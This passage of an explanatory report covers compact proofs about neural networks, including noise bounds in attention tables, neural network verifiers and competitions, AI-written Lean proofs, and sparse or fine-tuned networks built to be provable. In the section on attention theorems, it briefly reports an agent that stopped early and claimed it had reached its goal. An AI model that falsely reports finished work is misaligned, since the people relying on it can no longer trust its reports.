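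The computation also grows faster than the network. Doubling the number of tokens in the vocabulary at most doubles the number of weights but multiplies the number of operations in the cubic proof by about eight. For a typical language model with 50,000 tokens, v³ alone is 125 trillion, which is too many operations to check in the kernel.

Cryptography offers a different way to establish that a computation took place. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system meant to let a company prove that a response came from a particular model. It uses zkSNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that someone carried out a computation correctly. In principle, zkSNARKs could also show that C returned 0.95 on a particular set of weights, and checking the proof would take much less work than running C again.

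This would also work for brute force, which makes it almost too powerful for compact proofs. Someone could run a Max-of-4 network on every input and publish a short certificate that its accuracy is 0.9992. The certificate would be quick to check but would involve no understanding of the network, so a search that accepted such certificates would not favor explanations over brute force. The certificates also rely on the assumption that forging one is too hard, so they don't give the kind of certainty that a proof assistant does.

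### Verifiers that produce proofs

Another way to avoid trusting a long computation is to have the program produce a record that is easier to check. Researchers have developed this approach for neural network verifiers, the kind of software that Hadad and colleagues used to certify circuits. A verifier searches a given region of inputs for one that violates a given property. If it finds one, anybody can run the network on that input to confirm the violation. If it reports that none exists, users have to trust the report. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues point out that such a report can be false, because verifiers are complex programs that may contain bugs and usually round their numbers.

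Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero make verification difficult. If the sign of a neuron's input is known, the neuron is a linear function. If the sign is known for every neuron, the question becomes a set of linear equations and bounds, which standard methods can solve. Where a sign is unknown, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. This produces a tree of cases, each of which ends in a contradiction if the property holds.

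Each contradiction has a short certificate, which is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them up gives an expression that must equal zero, but which the bounds on the variables force to be negative. In a toy network from Isac and colleagues, the output is y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are the outputs of two neurons and so can't be negative. Suppose someone asks whether y can be −1 or less. The equation says that

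y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0

but if y is at most −1, the left side is also at most −1. This is a contradiction, so no such input exists. A checker can confirm this by simple arithmetic, without knowing how the verifier found the multipliers.

The verifier also stores many lemmas as it runs. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5 and its input is at most 7, then its input must be at most 5, because a positive input passes through unchanged. Such lemmas reduce the number of splits, but many turn out to be unnecessary, and the stored proofs become extremely large.

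Isac and colleagues remove the lemmas a proof doesn't need. Whenever the verifier reaches a contradiction, their program checks which bounds the certificate relies on, which lemmas produced those bounds, and which earlier lemmas those depended on. It then tries to find a smaller set that still suffices, and deletes the rest. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. In terms of compact proofs, the search takes slightly longer but produces a shorter proof.

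Even an 82% reduction makes a proof only about 5.6 times shorter, while the tree of cases can double with each additional neuron. For the digit network with 31 neurons, the worst case is about two billion combinations, although good lemmas rule out most of them. The method also requires piecewise-linear neurons, so it doesn't apply directly to softmax attention. The proofs cover regions of inputs, not average accuracy. A search for compact proofs could still borrow the division of labour, in which an elaborate, untrusted program finds the proof and a simple one checks it.

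### What AI provers have achieved

AI systems can now write proofs far longer than the soundness theorem for Max-of-4 would need. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude was following a known proof, but AI systems have also written computer-checkable proofs of new results. In 2026 OpenAI published one showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s.

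Early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that maps every theorem statement and how the statements depend on each other. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking. A soundness theorem for a large network would probably need similar organisation, with separate lemmas for attention, each MLP step and how errors pass between them.

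The work closest in spirit to compact proofs is on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that Gross co-founded. Gross and Agrawal are both among the paper's authors. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that no input would make it crash.

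According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into these libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, so the proofs are vastly more compact than a brute-force check of every input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the attempt to write the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

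Accounts of the total length differ. OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) both give about 180 million lines of Rocq, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. If each of the 239 entry points took that many, the total would be about 143 million, much closer to the lower figure.

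*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove key security properties of the messaging app Signal's core code. People have to trust only the roughly 26,000 lines that define those properties and the behaviour of the processor.

A proof about an 18,000-instruction program can follow the functions and loops that people wrote, each of which has a purpose. A Max-of-4 network, with its 8,300 weights, is about as large, but training leaves no such structure easily visible, so someone has to work out what to prove before a prover can start.

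### Theorems about attention

AI systems have also proved theorems about neural networks. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) determines how many attention heads a transformer needs for an important class of logical functions, which was the first question in the Manifund proposal. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent derived the main theorems in about 9.5 hours, from one prompt and without web access. It reasoned in ordinary mathematical language, and the researchers asked for a formal version in Lean afterwards.

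The theorems concern a transformer with a single attention layer whose input is a list of bits, x. The network answers yes if a final score is above a threshold. The agent showed that each head's contribution to this score always simplifies to

(a·x + b) / (c·x + d)

where a and c are lists of coefficients, one for each bit, and b and d are constants. This works because attention divides one weighted sum by another, and each sum is linear when every input is 0 or 1.

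A function that depends only on how many of the bits are 1 needs as many heads as the number of times its answer changes as this count goes up. "At least one bit is 1" changes once, from no to yes, so one head is enough. "Exactly two of the four bits are 1" changes twice and needs two heads. Parity, which is whether the count is odd, changes at every step and needs as many heads as there are bits.

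People were still closely involved. Viswanathan and colleagues worked hard to specify the question and the network precisely. In trial runs with a simpler prompt, the agent soon stopped and reported that it had reached its goal. Although the 9.5-hour run had no access to earlier results, the same system had already found the theorems in a previous run.

These results are about an architecture, not trained weights. The parity theorem shows that weights that compute parity exist if there are enough heads, and that none exist if there are too few. It doesn't show that any trained network computes parity, or how often a network trained to do so is correct.

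The formula for a single head could still be useful because, like a soundness theorem, it holds for all weights. For a trained network of this shape, a program could compute the coefficients and replace each head with its formula with no error. The proof would then have to show how often the formulas give the right answer without trying all 2ⁿ inputs, and understanding the particular weights would help with this.

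### Proving the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, people spend more of their time checking what the theorems say. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same shift in a cryptography project, where most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. A full cryptographic protocol can require people to check a thousand lines of Lean, but this was still much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

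Errors in formal statements are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of programming problems with specifications in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with mathematics papers in October 2026 did not state the theorem claimed in the paper.

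This could happen with Max-of-4 if the definition of `Correct` used ≤ in place of <. A network whose weights are all zero gives every answer the same score, so it would count as correct on every input, and Lean would accept a proof that its accuracy is 1. A statement about average loss can also fail if the dataset loads incorrectly and is empty. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so the average loss over an empty dataset is provably zero.

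Keles argues that a proof needs no outside review, but that its definitions and its model of the system do, and that a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This would be sensible for networks too, because people can examine a specific claim such as "accuracy of at least 0.95 on four numbers between 0 and 63, all equally likely, with exact arithmetic".

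For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could use a program to confirm that Claude's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. A claim about a newly trained network has no reference version, but a proved bound can still be checked quickly against the accuracy measured on a random sample of inputs. If the bound is well above that accuracy, something is wrong with the statement or with the weights in the file. This check would catch the all-zero network, which can't actually pick out the largest number, but it would miss an error that left the bound below the true accuracy.

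### From weights to a proved bound

Automating the whole process would mean giving a language model the weights of a trained network and a human-checked definition of its accuracy. The model would study the network, write a program that computes a bound on its accuracy, test the program against brute force on small examples, prove it sound in Lean and run it. None of the AI provers described above did this. They started from a theorem, a program or a mathematical question rather than from weights that nobody had explained.

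To measure progress, researchers would need a set of networks with a fixed theorem about each one. The 151 Max-of-4 networks and the 100 permutation networks would be a natural start, because the handwritten proofs provide a baseline. But these proofs are public, and a model might have memorised them, as apparently happened when Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on published circuits, so a fair test would also need networks trained on new tasks. It should also count the time Lean takes to check the soundness theorem, to rule out hidden brute-force calculations.

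The repair loop would be less helpful for this task than for ordinary theorems. Lean identifies the failed step in an invalid proof, but it gives no error message when a bound computation is sound and returns only 0.3 for a network with an accuracy of 0.9992. The language model has to work out which steps made the bound so loose.

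## Why the bounds weaken on larger networks

One of Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs for Max-of-4 loses more than half of its bound to small leftover numbers in the attention table, which have almost no effect on the network's answers. Larger networks contain far more of these numbers, and each extra layer can magnify the resulting errors.

### The leftovers in the attention table

The attention table is the product of four matrices. One turns the last token into a vector, one turns the token it might attend to into a vector, and the middle two determine how the network compares those vectors. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the table's main pattern (bigger tokens get more attention) is about 500 times as strong as the next strongest.

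A proof can save computation by splitting each of the four matrices into one or two main directions and a remainder, instead of multiplying the matrices together. The product then expands into 36 terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor is a main direction, so they are quick to compute exactly. The last term, the structureless noise, is the product of the four remainders, which look like random numbers.

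The proof needs an upper bound on how much the noise can distort a comparison between two tokens. The maximum distortion is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the noise table, and its true value is 1.85. On the same scale, the attention score rises by about 6.9 each time a token increases by 1, so the noise shifts a comparison by at most about a quarter of that amount.

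Finding the exact figure requires multiplying out all four remainders, which is the work a compact proof is meant to avoid. The table below gives the bounds from several methods that avoid some or all of this work. The last column converts each bound into steps of token size.

| Method | Bound on the difference | In steps of token size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
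| Row-difference trick, with two main directions removed from every matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Row-difference trick alone | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Largest stretch of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest stretches of the four remainders, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row-difference trick, repeated through all four remainders | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four remainders, multiplied together | 2,732 | 400 |

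### Why each shortcut loses so much

The row-difference trick bounds a product of two matrices, A and B, without multiplying them. For a row a of A, the difference between two entries of the product is at most

Σ |aₖ| · (largest gap between any two entries in row k of B)

with the sum running over the 32 coordinates of the vectors. This ignores signs and lets each coordinate pick a different pair of tokens as its worst case. For example, suppose there are only two coordinates, a is (1, 1), and two tokens have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both tokens score 1, so the true difference is 0, but the trick gives 1 + 1 = 2.

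The stretch of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. A comparison of two tokens corresponds to a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, which has length √2. The product of the remainders has a stretch of about 7.6, which gives a bound of 7.6 × √2, or about 10.7. This bound is too high because the direction that the matrix stretches most is a blend of many tokens, while a comparison involves only two.

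Measured separately, the four remainders have stretches of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these gives about 30, and a bound of 43. The estimate of 30 would be accurate only if each matrix mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next one stretches most. The remainders are not aligned in this way, so their product has a stretch of only 7.6.

Repeating the row-difference trick through all four matrices takes little more computation than reading each weight once. But it uses a separate worst case at every matrix, and no single pair of tokens could produce all of these worst cases.

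The overall size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is very quick to compute, but using it in a bound assumes that all the stretching happens in one direction. A random-looking matrix stretches in many directions. The four sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and making this mistake four times produces a bound nearly 1,500 times the true value.

With the rest of the proof unchanged, replacing the best shortcut with the repeated row-difference trick lowers the guaranteed accuracy for this network from 0.635 to 0.293. The last column of the table suggests why. If the noise could be worth 14 steps, the proof can't rule out that the network attends to 48 more than to 62. It can then certify only inputs whose maximum is at least 14 above every smaller number, which is about 40% of inputs.

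### Proving that nothing is there

The noise outside the attention table's main pattern contributes nothing by the usual experimental standards. Gross told Filan that replacing the table with its main pattern probably makes the network slightly more accurate. But that experiment only measures the effect of the noise actually present, while a proof has to allow for the worst effect the noise could have.

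The difference between the typical and worst-case total error grows with the number of errors. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, because most of them cancel. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 10. With a million errors, the typical total is 10 and the worst case is 10,000.

A proof could avoid assuming the worst case if it could use some mechanism that keeps the noise small. Gross and colleagues looked for one by replacing the entries of the four remainders with random numbers of similar size. The largest row difference then averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real network. So the real noise has a little structure, which makes it larger. The noise seems to be small simply because random numbers tend to cancel, but the fact that this happens in most matrices doesn't prove that it happens in these four.

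In slides from February 2024, Gross writes "How???" after the figure 1.85 and later asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of the noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

Some noise is a side effect of useful parts of the network. A language model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, and reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. This interference can't simply be removed, because the network uses the same directions elsewhere.

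Gross illustrated the difficulty to Filan using random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so they interfere very little. But showing that a particular set of vectors is nearly orthogonal means checking every pair. The largest Gemma crosscoders have about a million features, which makes about 550 billion pairs.

Gross said in 2025 that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. Choosing the vectors by a systematic rule that limits their overlap would avoid this, but training has already chosen them. AI systems have since settled at least one famous open problem in that field, VP ≠ VNP. They might find a faster check for random vectors or prove that none exists.

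### Non-linear layers

Filan asked why a proof shouldn't just multiply out the matrices, since that takes far less work than running the network on every input. Gross agreed. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, one multiplication takes about ten trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

The main difficulty comes from non-linear steps between matrices. Two consecutive matrices can be merged into one that works for every input. With a layer of neurons between them, the merged matrix depends on which neurons are active, so the number of possible matrices can double with each added neuron. According to Gross, accounting for all the ways the non-linear steps might interact amounts to running the network on every input.

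Modular addition shows how this weakens a bound even when people understand the network well. Gross described the neurons in one such network as thin rectangles under a curve, whose areas add up to an approximate integral. The researchers know where the rectangles are but not why the approximation is so good. Rectangles that are too tall in one place make up for others that are too short elsewhere, but a proof that can't show which errors cancel has to add up the sizes of all of them. Gross called the resulting bounds "kind of bad".

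### Depth

In the crosscoder argument, each layer can multiply the error from earlier layers by its Lipschitz constant (the most it can stretch a distance). Suppose that a network has 32 layers, each with a constant of 2, and that the error at the start is 0.001. The limit on the error is then about:

- 1 after 10 layers
- 1,000 after 20 layers
- 4.3 million after 32 layers

To keep the final error below 0.1, the initial error would have to be less than 0.00000000003. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent differences that small near 1. The example assumes that only the first layer introduces an error. If every layer adds 0.001, the bound on the final error doubles to about 8.6 million.

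The result depends heavily on the constant. If it were 1.1, the initial error would grow only 21-fold over 32 layers, to 0.021, and if it were 1, the error would not grow at all.

The true error is usually far below the limit. Multiplying Lipschitz constants assumes that every layer receives the error in the direction to which it is most sensitive, which is the same mistake as multiplying the stretches of the four remainders. In Max-of-4, that mistake made the bound on the noise four times too large. If it did the same at each of 32 layers, the final limit would be about 18 billion billion times too large.

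This growth is one reason the crosscoder bounds for a whole language model are vacuous. The Topos Institute slides list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. They suggest starting with induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, as a small test case.

### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

Brute force quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. The published estimate for brute-forcing Max-of-20 is about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. By the same estimates, GPT-3's training computation would be enough to brute-force inputs of only about nine numbers. Gross told Filan that Max-of-20 would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4, but this is a large underestimate, because GPT-4's training used nowhere near 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as GPT-3's.

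A language model's larger vocabulary makes brute force even harder. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence.

Compact proofs avoid this explosion, but longer inputs still weaken them. Suppose a sub-cubic proof counts only inputs in which every smaller number is at least 3 below the maximum. About 12% of four-number inputs fail this condition, compared with about 47% of 20-number inputs, because a longer input has more numbers that could fall close to the maximum.

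### What standard verifiers can do

Other software, known as neural network verifiers, already proves facts about networks with millions of weights. Since 2020, researchers have compared these verifiers in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part and the organisers used 25 sets of problems. In a typical problem, the verifier must determine whether a network that classifies an image correctly would still do so after any change to the image up to a given size.

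The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the network sizes and the properties to be proved. The examples below show how much these vary.

| Network | Weights | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The answer stays the same when some or all of one image's pixel values change slightly |
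| Image generator joined to a checker | 500,000 to 68 million | The generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance, for small ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same when each pixel value of one image changes by at most 1/255 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable throughout a region of states described by six numbers |

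The largest of these networks has over 16,000 times as many weights as a Max-of-4 network. But the transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation.

The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The image generator has up to 68 million weights, but the verifier has to consider only small ranges of five inputs. The drone property covers a whole region of states, but its network is very small. None of the four problems combines a large network with a wide range of complex inputs, which a proof about a language model would have to handle.

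Verification is easier in a small region around one image, where most neurons stay either active or inactive and the verifier has to split into cases for only a few of them. Over a whole distribution, almost every neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so the number of cases becomes very large.

Covering the distribution with small regions doesn't work either. The transformers' images consist of 3,072 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels. A region that lets each value change by 1/255 in either direction includes three levels per value, so it contains about one in 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ of all possible images. Most possible images are static, but the meaningful ones are still far too varied to cover one region at a time.

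Text causes a further problem because changing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a slightly altered image looks almost identical. In Max-of-4, changing one number can change the right answer. A proof that the model's answer stays the same for nearby inputs would therefore not show that the answer is correct.

Verifiers also check whether a property holds for every input in a region, so a single failure makes it false. A bound on average accuracy instead needs a way to count the inputs on which the network succeeds.

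AI is already good at building these tools. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built the 2026 runner-up, a verifier called vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques with a case-splitting method they call "maybe new". The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, came out of years of academic research. So AI can help improve general methods for bounding errors, though vibecheck doesn't try to find out what a network has learned.

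### Three reasons a search can fail

An AI system searching for a compact proof may find only loose bounds because nobody has found the right interpretation, as with the copying in Max-of-4's output table. Gross told Filan that attempts to shorten the modular-addition proof kept getting stuck at points that turned out not to be understood after all.

More capable AI could fix the weak bounds by testing far more explanations than people can, and a valid proof would confirm a good one. People have missed structure before, as two research teams did with the networks that combine permutations.

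A search can also fail when the interpretation is right but connecting it to the weights takes too much computation. In the attention table, for example, the main pattern is clear and almost all the difficulty lies in bounding the noise. More capable AI could fix part of this problem, because finding a better inequality is ordinary mathematics. Lowering the noise bound from 97 to 5.67 more than doubled the guaranteed accuracy, and an AI system might find a method that gets closer to 1.85 with equally little computation. These techniques carry over between tasks, so such an improvement would probably help with other networks too.

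Finally, there may be no short proof to find. A network's performance could depend on millions of small coincidences with no common cause, and the only way to confirm them might be to carry out the whole computation. In that case, even a more capable AI could only suggest changing the network or accepting something weaker than a proof.

When a search fails to find a good bound, experiments can give some clues about why. If replacing part of a network with its interpretation makes the network much less accurate, the interpretation is wrong or incomplete. If the accuracy holds but the bound becomes very weak, the interpretation is probably good and the hard part is bounding what it leaves out. If random numbers would weaken the bound about as much as this remainder does, there is probably no hidden mechanism that a proof could use. That wouldn't show that a short proof is impossible, so a search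 might continue long after it had any chance of success.

### Gross's forecast

In 2025, Gross was cautiously optimistic about proofs for networks that people are willing to change. If the stakes justified the expense, developers could adjust a model to match their partial interpretation of it, then prove something about the adjusted version. Gross expected this to be very difficult but had not found any fundamental obstacle.

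Gross had little hope of finding compact proofs about deployed models as they are. He thought the only realistic proofs were close to brute force, with a few near-duplicate inputs merged. For example, a model almost always treats two capitalisations of a word alike, so a proof might run the model on only one of two texts that differ only in capitalisation. If 5% of the texts in a dataset were duplicates of this kind, the proof would save at most 5% of the computation. Gross expected most interpretations more complicated than this to make the bound useless.

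A model's design can shorten proofs somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 has between 600 and 700 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Gross estimated that even a brute-force proof about it would be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion weights. This saving is useful, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs.

Gross's pessimism about unmodified models has held up so far, but it predates AI systems that can write millions of lines of checked proof. These systems make success more likely when a proof lacks an interpretation or a better inequality. When the obstacle is noise with no short explanation, progress depends on whether people can remove the noise without damaging the network.

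## Retraining the network, or replacing it with code, so that a proof is possible

A proof has to allow for every part of a network that the interpretation leaves out, including parts that do nothing useful. People who control the network can avoid much of this difficulty by retraining it to match the interpretation more closely, or by having an AI system rewrite what the network has learned as ordinary code and using the code instead. Either way, the proof covers only the new system, so they would have to deploy that one.

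### Fine-tuning away the unexplained parts

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further. In a June 2024 post accompanying the Max-of-4 study, Gross and colleagues suggested fine-tuning networks to remove structureless noise. Once an interpretation covers a network's main behaviour on all inputs, further training can penalise whatever the interpretation doesn't explain. Gross told Filan in 2025 about advising projects that were trying this.

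In Max-of-4, the change might be very small. The noise in the attention table is a product of four remainders, so it disappears if any one of them is zero. Two of the remainders belong to the matrices that turn tokens into vectors, and copying also depends on those matrices. The other two affect only attention. Setting one of those to zero would lower the noise bound from 5.67 to 0. The edited network would probably still be accurate, and a brute-force check could confirm this in about a minute. Further training could repair any damage.

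Language models also contain interference from parts that are useful elsewhere, and this is harder to remove. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, calls the resulting unwanted connections "interference weights". They can join two features that never interact on real text, which makes the connection look meaningful when it isn't. If researchers could identify these weights accurately, removing them might leave a sparse model whose remaining weights show its real circuits.

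A reader of the 2024 post proposed adding random noise throughout a network during training and use. Any mechanism the network relies on would then have to be stronger than the noise, so researchers could treat weaker leftover effects as unimportant. A proof would still have to bound the combined size of those effects.

IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a method that already adjusts language models to fit an explanation. Replacing a layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's version of it normally makes a model's predictions worse. The method keeps the autoencoder fixed and trains small corrections to the model, affecting at most 3% of its weights, so that the replacement does less damage. (The crosscoder interaction penalty instead changes the explanation and leaves the model alone.) Training takes only 15 million tokens, but it reduces the average damage, not the worst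 case.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, simplified attention in existing models by giving every pair of tokens a gate that either lets information through or blocks it. They then trained the models to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B, so the probability that the models give to the correct next token fell by about 2% and 5%, respectively.

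Circuits in the altered models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections, so a proof would have far fewer terms. But the open gates vary from text to text, so the proof would also have to show which gates stay closed across a whole group of inputs.

Researchers can also start with the explanation. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, begins with weights that carry out a known algorithm and limits how far training can move them. The starting network doesn't have to perform well on real data. A compact proof could use the distance moved to bound the error. If a layer's weights have moved by a total of 0.1, its output for an input of length 1 changes by at most 0.1. Later layers could still magnify that change, and bounds based on the overall size of a matrix were the loosest for Max-of-4.

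### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A weight of zero has no effect, so a proof doesn't need to bound its effect. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao gives this as the method's big advantage, because it rules out interference weights. Having fewer connections also brings the worst case closer to the typical case. With 1,000 random errors of equal size, the worst possible total is about 32 times the typical one, but with four errors it is twice the typical one.

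Gao and colleagues looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the loss on that task low, and fixed the removed parts at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single quotes from double quotes. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

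Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. The full model failed on such lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A theorem that the model closes lists correctly would therefore have to limit the length of the list.

The main drawback of these models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when data is limited, sparse training can match ordinary training with an eighth to a tenth of the computation. But that work aims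 for efficiency, and saving computation may require much less sparsity than making circuits readable does.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a larger model, with 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in Lean proofs. At its sparsest, 90% of them are zero, which still leaves about 42 million nonzero weights.

### Whether sparse circuits are small enough for proofs

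The circuits themselves are small enough to analyse, and the string circuit's nine connections are far easier to work with than the 8,300 weights of a Max-of-4 network. A proof about the full model is harder, because it can't assume that everything outside the circuit stays at its average activity. The string circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. The bracket circuit's components have 283, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. A proof would have to bound what arrives through all of these connections, as well as anything else that affects the output.

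A theorem about one narrow task, such as closing short strings, looks like a realistic first target. A guarantee about Python code in general would have to account for everything else the model does.

Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the removal procedure can produce misleading ones. The procedure even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

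In another test, Drori looked for circuits using only sentences that mention one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such cases. A search that scored circuits by size and task loss would have accepted them. A proof about the full model based on such a circuit would not give a tight bound, because it would also have to account for the parts the model really uses.

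Language models can help interpret the weights that remain after sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the sparse model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to predict where that weight matters. A function passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, and if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75% of the damage while restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

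On new text, this reliably explained 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The functions could help a proof sort inputs into cases. But they predict when a weight matters, not what it does, and most non-zero weights have no such explanation.

### Certifying explanations when the input is paraphrased

Developers can also train an explanation to be easier to verify. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff tried this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), after testing how robust existing explanations are to rewording a sentence. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders in five open models. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP step using a small number of active features.

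They took sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with several meanings in each. They then reworded the text before that word by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the model's activity at the chosen word for each version and drew a box around the results. An optimiser then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20.

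The table shows the overlap between the two sets, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so 0.33 means that half of the 20 features stayed the same.

| Model | Explanation | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
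| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, a full rephrasing reduced the autoencoder's overlap to 0.05, or about two features in 20. The optimiser may have missed even worse points. But the box also contains points that no real sentence would produce, so ordinary paraphrasing may matter less than these figures suggest. GPT-2 itself changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-synonym versions, and a faithful explanation should reflect such changes.

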